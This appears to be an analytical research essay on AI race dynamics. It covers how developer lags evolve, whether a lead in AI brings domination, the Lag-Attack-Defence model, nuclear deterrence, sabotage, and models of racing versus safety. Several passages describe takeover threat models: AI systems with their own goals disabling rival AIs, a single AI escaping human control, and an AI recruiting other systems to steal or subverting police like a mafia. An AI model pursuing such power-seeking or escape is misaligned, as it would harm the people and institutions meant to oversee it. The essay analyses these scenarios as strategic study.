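Better methods and more chips both advance AI, but they affect a rival's lag differently because methods are far easier to copy than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and he gave figures to support this. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips could do that many in 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

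Many companies could afford that, so a rival with Anthropic's methods might not need Anthropic's data centres. For this reason, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries about how far advanced AI could spread. A commenter replying to the post points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Training one model is also much cheaper than discovering how to train it. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

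An advantage in chips could become even more important when AI does the research. Under Cotra's formula, a rival with half the leader's chips and equally good researchers works at 71 per cent of the leader's speed. If AI does all the research, chips also supply the labour, and the rival's speed falls to 50 per cent. The rival would then need two months to make the progress the leader makes in one, so its lag would grow by a month for every month of the leader's work.

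The lag between OpenAI and Anthropic, measured in calendar time, will probably stay the same, because they buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and have recently made some of the same discoveries. But if both companies use their own models to double their pace of research, a two-month lag will equal four months of progress at the old pace.

The lag would widen if one developer built a much better AI researcher and kept it for internal use. Working at four times the ordinary pace for two months, that developer would make eight months of ordinary progress, six more than a rival at the old pace. Chinese developers are also likely to fall further behind if research depends increasingly on chips, since they have far fewer.

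The gap would close if the leader sold its best research model promptly, as competition for customers encourages it to do, or if someone stole the model. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. The recipe would help much less than the model, because the thief would still have to train it. If that took three months, a leader working at four times the ordinary pace would meanwhile make another year's worth of ordinary progress.

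## When a lead lets one developer overpower the rest

A leader with a much better AI would still have to use it before its rival caught up, while other companies, governments and armies tried to stop it.

### Market leadership, military superiority and domination

A company could sell 90 per cent of the world's AI and still have to pay taxes and obey the courts. Military superiority is more dangerous, but it can also fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States spends many times more on its armed forces than the whole North Korean economy produces, yet it can't safely disarm North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

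Arguments about AI often assume that military superiority would lead to domination. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give "a decisive military advantage", and warns that authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) makes a more modest claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, would probably give its developer military advantages of an uncertain kind. That claim could be true even if no one came to rule the world.

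### Fast, slow and moderate takeoffs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the first project and the second. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at once, and none is likely to get overwhelmingly far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

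Bostrom doubted that better communication could eliminate lags. If one project's approach turns out to work better, a rival might need many months to switch to it, even if it can watch the leader closely. A reader of Katja Grace's post objected that a rival able to do that could copy and run the leader's code. Another reader replied that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing.

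Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up very unequal. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes nine slow months to reach the crossover, when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and three fast months to finish. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover, and Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. With a two-month lead, it would finish a month after its rival reached the crossover, and its advantage would be much less secure.

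Imitation usually helps followers, but Bostrom thought it might stop helping those who fall too far behind. He compared them to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind. The leader's methods may depend on technology that the follower doesn't have. A project that relies on AI instead of people would also have fewer employees for rivals to hire or bribe, which would close off one of the main ways knowledge now passes between AI companies.

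The comparison leaves out how long it takes to overpower a rival. A leader could finish its takeoff first and then need five years to gain control, by which time everyone else might have caught up.

### The time to attack and the time to defend

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein included that time in their Lag-Attack-Defence model, from a 2023 draft. In the model, two AI systems pursue goals of their own, and the first will disable the second if it can. An attack succeeds unless the second system has finished its defence.

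Their takeoff begins when an AI with general intelligence comes into existence. It ends when the AI is acting freely and is able to attack or defend, which may be well before it becomes superintelligent. If *T* is the takeoff time, *L* the lag, *A* the time an attack takes and *D* the time a defence takes, the leader's attack is ready at *T* + *A* and the rival's defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. The takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels, and the outcome is unipolar if

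*A* < *L* + *D*

For example, suppose an attack takes four months and a defence takes two:

| Lag | Takeoff | Leader's attack is ready | Rival's defence is ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | Month 10 | Month 9 | Both survive |
| 3 months | 6 months | Month 10 | Month 11 | Leader dominates |
| 1 month | 24 months | Month 28 | Month 27 | Both survive |
| 3 months | 24 months | Month 28 | Month 29 | Leader dominates |

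The rival survives a one-month lag but not a three-month one, and a longer takeoff doesn't change this. The inequality also implies that if an attack takes less time than a defence, the leader wins however small its lead, and that the leader wins if an attack takes less time than the lag, because the rival won't have begun its defence when the attack ends.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the model with someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long. With the probabilities they assign to this person, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 per cent. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that an attack takes days, and nobody has a good estimate of how long an attack would take. With today's lag of about two months and a defence that also takes two months, the leader would win only if its attack took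 less than four months.

The best evidence comes from computer security, where attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides have few resources. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. If both sides have the resources to find all 100, the defender can repair every one, and the attacker has no way in.

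Defenders also have to install their repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until the first half of 2027 to stop using the cryptography in which their models found weaknesses, and many other organisations will probably take longer. That suggests *D* could be many months even for defenders who know about the problem. But disabling a rival for good takes more than breaking into its computers, so *A* could be much longer than a single break-in takes.

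#### Does the speed of takeoff really not matter?

The result seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought that takeoff speed was one of the main things that decided the outcome. But the result depends on two assumptions that are probably false.

One assumption is that both systems take equally long to go through takeoff. If the leader needs three months and the rival needs six, perhaps because it has fewer chips, a rival that starts one month late finishes four months late and loses in the example above. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that making an AI safe may slow it down, which would give the more careful developer a longer takeoff.

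The other assumption is that an attack always beats an unfinished defence and never beats a finished one, however capable the two systems are. Economists who study conflict usually let the odds depend on each side's strength. In one common formula, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest for future versions, the leader's chance of winning is

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the resources that the leader and the rival put into the fight, and *m* is how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. Suppose that *m* is 2 and that each side's resources are proportional to its capability. If capability doubles every year, a two-month lead gives the leader a 56 per cent chance of winning. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader four times as capable as its rival and gives it a 94 per cent chance. Bostrom was therefore right, in this version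 of the model, that speed matters.

#### When attacking is a choice

In the basic model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it decide whether an attack is worth the risk. Suppose the leader values domination at 100, peace with its rival at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it values a failed attack at 50 instead, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. Making failure worse for the attacker therefore makes a unipolar outcome less likely. Trade between the two sides can have this effect, because a failed attacker loses that trade.

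The model also assumes that the two systems can't reach a bargain. This assumption is based on the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who showed in 1995 that rivals may fight even when both would prefer a deal, because each side hides its true strength or can't be trusted to keep its word.

Letting the rival attack as well makes little difference. Its attack would succeed only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time, and preparing an attack would leave the rival undefended.

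Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. A developer that might be second has to worry that somebody else will attack first, so defence becomes more attractive. This is close to the present situation, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can be sure it is ahead.

Additional rivals also make domination less likely, since the leader has to defeat all of them. If its attack had an 80 per cent chance of success against each of five rivals and the results were independent, it would defeat all five only 33 per cent of the time. But if all five ran software with the same flaw, a single attack might work on them all.

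### The American nuclear monopoly

The four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs are the most obvious test of whether a lead in one decisive technology brings domination. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured using the monopoly to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1946 the United States instead offered to put nuclear technology under international control, and Stalin refused.

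One explanation is that the United States couldn't have dominated the world even if it had tried. It had about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948, when only about thirty of its bombers could carry them. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it.

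American officers reached a similar conclusion at the time. In May 1949, three months before the first Soviet atomic test, a committee under General Hubert Harmon reviewed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. But it didn't think this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing quickly into western Europe.

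In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, *A* was longer than the monopoly. The United States might have shortened *A* with an all-out effort to build bombs from 1945, but it didn't make one.

A second possible explanation is that its leaders did not want to. An attack would have killed millions of people who had recently been allies, and the American public wanted its soldiers home. The government also thought it had more time than it did. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

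Both explanations are probably partly right. The Harmon report is good evidence that the United States lacked the means for most of the period, but we can't tell from one case what the country would have done with a thousand bombs in 1946. A lead in AI might also be more useful than a lead in bombs, because AI could help with intelligence, persuasion, cyberattacks and the design of new weapons.

Bostrom thought an AI with a decisive advantage would be less likely than a government to hold back from using it. People seldom stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the other 15. Everyone who might be excluded later has a reason to oppose the first step. A single AI would not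 have this problem, though a company's staff would.

### Cortés and Pizarro

A reader of Grace's post gave the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive advantage. In each case a few hundred men with better technology overthrew an empire of millions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in one afternoon in November 1532.

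As other readers objected, technology was only part of the cause. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power. Several years before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to a civil war between two of his sons.

The Spaniards also had a lot of help. Fewer than a thousand of them took part in the siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples who wanted to end Aztec rule. Cortés had also received reinforcements, including most of the men the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him.

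Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the discussion that allies don't weaken the comparison, because an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war and end up in charge afterward. This seems right, though only to a point. The conquests show that a small group can gain control of a much larger society without outproducing it, if the society is divided and the group captures the people who run it.

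The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are much weaker evidence about a lead of a few months. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons, guns or horses and had never met anyone who did, so they were not rivals a few months behind in developing the same technology. Even with these advantages, the Spaniards needed decades to finish conquering Peru. By 1536 some Inca soldiers were using captured Spanish weapons and horses, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

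### One company against the world economy

Paul Christiano argued against a unipolar outcome because he estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. When a reader of Grace's post replied that the team might only have to overcome the major armies, Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. His answer fits the spending figures, since a thousand times a billion dollars is $1 trillion and the world spent about $1.8 trillion on its armed forces in 2014, when he was writing. A developer that spends a hundred billion dollars today would need only a 27-fold jump to match the $2.7 trillion the world spent in 2024. But it would still have to turn that productivity into working weapons, and governments would probably notice.

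The same reader suggested that the team could steal what others produce. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, and that governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it take theirs. The reader suggested that an AI might behave more like the Italian mafia, which runs legal businesses, takes over parts of the police and disrupts the rest. It could also set up other AI systems to steal for it, so nobody could hold it responsible.

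Both men thought the outcome depended on surprise. Christiano accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he expected the world to be prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. His objection is therefore stronger against a company that tries to outgrow everyone in public over several years than against one that keeps its best system secret and attacks a few vital targets.

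### Seizure and sabotage

Governments can act before a developer is strong enough to threaten them. Bostrom expected powerful states to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. He thought they might try to steal foreign projects, or destroy those they could not steal.

If a government seized a company, it would stop the company from dominating it, but it would also gain the company's lead. If it merged several companies, it might combine their methods and chips and get further ahead of other countries.

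In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that they saw as an imminent danger to their survival, which would discourage everyone from racing ahead. They call this Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The means of sabotage range from cyberattacks on data centres to military strikes on the computers and power supplies that training needs, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

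Sabotage could save a rival even if it only delayed the leader. In the earlier example with a six-month takeoff and a three-month lag, the leader's attack was ready in month ten and the rival's defence in month eleven. If sabotage delayed the leader by two months, its attack would not be ready until month twelve, and both would survive.

The saboteur has to learn of the threat in time, however. Outsiders already struggle to tell what the leading developers can do with unreleased models, and a project that AI speeds up could become dangerous between one intelligence report and the next. A strike on a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

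The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence fails in a strict winner-take-all race because a state may fear losing its sovereignty more than being destroyed. But the race is winner-take-all only if the winner can dominate the others. If rivals can still defend themselves after losing, they have less reason to risk destruction to win.

Leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI could matter more than the facts. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they expect AI to do. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to become invincible might attack to prevent it. Mueller adds that sabotage, assassinations and cyberattacks can be hard to trace, which makes them harder to deter with threats of retaliation.

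### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack already has much of its defence in place before any AI takeoff begins. If those weapons still work, a lead of two months or even two years in AI won't let another country safely conquer it.

In the same collection, Fearon argues that they would still work. A leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all its enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence against those that survived. He thinks AGI would provide neither, because both tasks are extremely complex and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The enemy can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its bombs.

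To destroy a large nuclear arsenal completely, an attacker needs near-certain success against each weapon. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200, and on average two will survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.95 per cent against each one.

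The strongest reply is that the weapons' chances of surviving might not be independent, because an AI that broke into the command system could disable every weapon at once. Disconnected systems and several means of delivery are therefore very important to Fearon's argument, and countries that neglect them would be taking a serious risk.

According to an article in Lawfare, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, the world is in grave danger whoever wins.

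Fearon seems right about invasion, at least for a lead of a few months. But deterrence protects against only some of the ways a leader could gain power. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the others would depend on another country's promise to protect them. Nuclear threats would also do little to stop a propaganda campaign or growing dependence on a foreign company's AI. Bostrom imagined a leader so persuasive that other nations would lay down their arms voluntarily, and Fearon worries that AGI could make mass subversion easier.

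The US government, not nuclear weapons, protects one American AI company from another, as long as the government remains stronger than both and neither company controls it.

### Is the world safer with one power or several?

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, observes that in most scenarios where AGI arrives soon, control ends up in one place. It describes a hopeful version of this unipolar outcome, in which AI companies work closely with a government or become part of it, and a disastrous one, in which a single AI escapes human control.

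Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that act on their own goals, and tentatively conclude that several would be safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, the chance of a good outcome is also 10 per cent. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share those values, and people could form alliances with them, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

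How much this helps depends on how many friendly systems we would need. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent, but the chance that most of them are is about 1 in 7,000. A single friendly AI might protect people if the other nine distrusted one another, but probably not if they could cooperate.

The systems would probably not be independent anyway, because the leading developers share many methods and staff. A mistake that makes one company's AI dangerous could easily be present in the others. If all ten systems turned out alike, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all were friendly and a 90 per cent chance that none was, the same odds as with a single AI.

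Several powerful systems might also fight for years, and the fighting could kill people even if nobody meant them harm. Suppose a world with several systems has a 30 per cent chance of going well if it avoids lasting conflict and no chance otherwise, while a world with one system has a 10 per cent chance. The world with several systems would then be safer only if the chance of lasting conflict were below two thirds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of conflict could reverse their conclusion.

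If AI systems reliably obey their owners, a unipolar outcome would put a single company or government in charge of everyone else, with nobody able to remove it if it ruled badly. Several powers could check one another, but each additional owner of a very capable AI might misuse it. Fearon thinks the main danger from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A dominant power might be able to prevent that, whereas rivals would have to agree on how to do it.

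## What the runner-up loses and how racing affects caution

Elisha Gray lost the telephone patent because he came second. OpenAI lost much less by releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, because it could still sell its model to anyone who preferred it. A developer that expects to lose everything if it comes second has more reason to hurry and skip safety work than one that expects to share the market.

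### Four ways for a winner to take all

A runner-up can lose the right to use its own invention, because a patent holder can stop rivals from using it even if they made it independently. AI developers rely more on secrecy, which protects them much less because it doesn't stop a rival from working out the same method and using it. Regulation could also shut rivals out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) mention critics who warn that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in front.

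Scale and network effects can also favour one firm. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers can spend the most on the next model. This tends to leave a few large firms, but not necessarily one. Network effects are weaker in AI than in telephones, because a telephone is useless if nobody else has one, while an AI model works about as well for its first customer as for its millionth.

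The evidence so far fits a shared market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot to the public about four months later. By October 2025 OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users, and Google counted 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app. The figures aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who use the app less than once a week, but Google clearly hadn't lost the market by starting late.

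Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a market by making each laboratory's chance of winning the main commercial prize proportional to e^(−*κT*), where *T* is the month in which it reaches the goal and *κ* measures how much being early matters. If *κ* is zero, all laboratories have an equal chance, and if it is very large, the first to arrive is nearly certain to win. At Gan's value of 0.075, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize. A two-month lead gives it a 37 per cent chance, compared with one third if it had no lead. Gan chose this value so that the laboratories in the model would race at an assumed speed, and did not estimate it from sales.

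Cumulative advantage works more slowly. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton named it after a line in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". Well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equal work, which brings them more resources and then more credit. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers on a project they had shared equally, but readers gave most of the credit to Lewontin, who was already better known.

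A lead in AI can grow in the same way, because better models earn money for chips and help with the next round of research. But Merton added that such gaps widen only until other processes dampen them. In AI, those processes include imitation, staff moving between companies, and investors willing to pay for a second attempt. So far they seem to have been strong enough to keep a lead from growing indefinitely, since Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI by October 2026.

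Patents, customers and revenue have value only while a government protects them. A developer or state that could overpower its rivals would need none of these assets, and the runner-up could lose everything. People who call AI a race that must be won usually have this use of force in mind.

### Is it a race?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that important technologies seldom have a lasting winner. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers. Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber. Countries without one had slightly worse planes, a much smaller disadvantage than lacking nuclear weapons. A developer two years behind would likewise have a somewhat worse AI.

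He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind could become hopelessly outclassed overnight. But he thinks nobody could correct the mistakes of an AI that improved so quickly, so the winner would probably lose control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that the assumptions that might motivate states to race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous.

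Alexander says little about a takeoff that lasts a year or two, which might be fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter and slow enough for a careful developer to find its mistakes. His examples are technologies that took decades to spread, so latecomers had plenty of time to catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view on his website, Situational Awareness. His main precedent is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had ample time to prepare its defenses, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a few months might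 be enough if the takeoff were fast.

He thinks this advantage would defeat even nuclear deterrence, for instance by locating submarines or sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles. James Fearon's doubts about a perfect first strike apply here. The coalition in 1991 also fought with weapons it had already built and trained with, whereas a leader in AI might have excellent designs within months and still need years to manufacture them.

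Even if a lead is valuable, racing for it may be a mistake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can compete hard for something that isn't in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities racing to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and a city shouldn't want one just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

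A small calculation shows when Grace is right. Suppose two equal developers value winning safely at 100, losing to a safe rival at 40 and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected value of 70. If only one races, it always wins. If both race, their chances are even again. The left-hand column gives the risk of disaster if one or both race.

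| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 80 | 32 | 56 |
| 40% | 70 | 60 | 24 | 42 |

If the risk is 20 per cent, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that supporters of racing see AI this way and argues that they are wrong, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the risk is 40 per cent, a developer that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful itself.

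The two developers may also disagree about the risk, in which case the less worried one can lead the other to race. If one puts the risk at 20 per cent, it will race. The other may put it at 40 per cent and much prefer that nobody raced, but it will then race as well, because racing gives it a payoff of 42 rather than 24.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how rivalry affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

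A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Team A has a capability of 1.5, Team B has 1.2, and enmity is 0.5.

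1. If A chooses complete safety, its score is 0.5. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it a prospect worth almost 0.7. Letting A win is worth only 0.5 to B, so B cuts its precautions.
2. A then has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead, and B cuts again.
3. The cuts end when A's safety reaches 0.6 and its score is 0.9. To beat that, B would have to go below 0.3, and a win would then be worth less than 0.3. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is exactly 0.3, so B stops competing.

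A builds the first AI, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent. If its lead were 0.5 or more, there would be no chance of disaster.

More teams usually mean a closer finish. When *µ* is 2, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster:

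| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Ignorance makes this race safer because a team that knows nothing can't tell when lowering its safety would help it. In the first column, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But it also adds a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, and the two effects cancel out.

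A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger comes from any close finish between the top two, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

However, extra teams make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be weak. With *µ* at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

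Less enmity lowers the danger in every version of the model. The three researchers suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI for which skipping precautions saves little time.

### Where later models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one state's score is ahead by *g*, its chance of winning is

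1 / (1 + e^(−*mg*))

e is about 2.718, and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 55 per cent if *m* is 2, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 99 per cent if it is 50.

This partly reverses the result about information. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, and have little to gain from cutting corners when they learn they are close. The race is still at least as safe when states know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own.

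They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and had 40 in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can cause haste, but it doesn't show that anyone made the missiles less safe.

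Their other main example is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some physicists still worried about it when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project for years, but it can't explain why the test went ahead, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

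Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reverse the result about close races when the rivals are bitter enemies. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait until it can do so more safely. A state that is far behind gives up. A state that is moderately behind a bitter enemy may gamble, because it will probably lose if it waits. Catching up reduces the danger, because the laggard can then get the same performance with less risk and has a fair chance of winning without a gamble. When enmity is only moderate, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

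The models differ mainly in who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues make the risk depend only on the winner's precautions. Stafford and colleagues let the laggard deploy a dangerous system too, which fits AI better, since the second developer could also lose control of its AI. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology slightly safer can increase the total danger, because states that had held back may then use it.

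*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives weak support to the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In the experiment, 338 people played a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor, with players more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so.

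*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a shared disaster is unlikely to make rivals slow down on their own. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser alike, so a developer that holds back gains little if its rival goes ahead anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger grows as the leading AI gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, even though it cares only about profit. At levels in between, the firms may race or the leader may wait. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps in this model, where firms can respond to what they see, although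 it hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses its precautions once.

Developers also go faster when the runner-up loses more. Gan assumes that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If being early mattered half as much for the prize, they would take 29 months and the chance would be 49 per cent. If it mattered twice as much, they would take under 15 months and the chance would be 81 per cent. These percentages follow from an assumed scenario, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

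### What developers have done so far

Rivalry has already changed at least one important safety commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for dangerous models.

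Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The change fits the table of payoffs above, in which a worried developer stops being careful once it expects its rival to race. But a company that wants to move fast has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. The change also concerns what Anthropic would do in future, and doesn't show that the company shortened any test.

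But a close rival doesn't always make a developer hurry, at least when the danger is specific and the delay is short. In one case, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model too dangerous for general use, and it didn't rush out a public version when OpenAI released a comparable model.

Rivalry can also reduce outside scrutiny. For example, Anthropic cut evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other developers. Governments face similar pressure. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

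### What a lead can pay for

A short lag makes it harder for the leader to dominate, but leaves the leader less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might need to stop for six months in the middle of a takeoff to make sure its AI is safe. He writes that a country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, while one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety".

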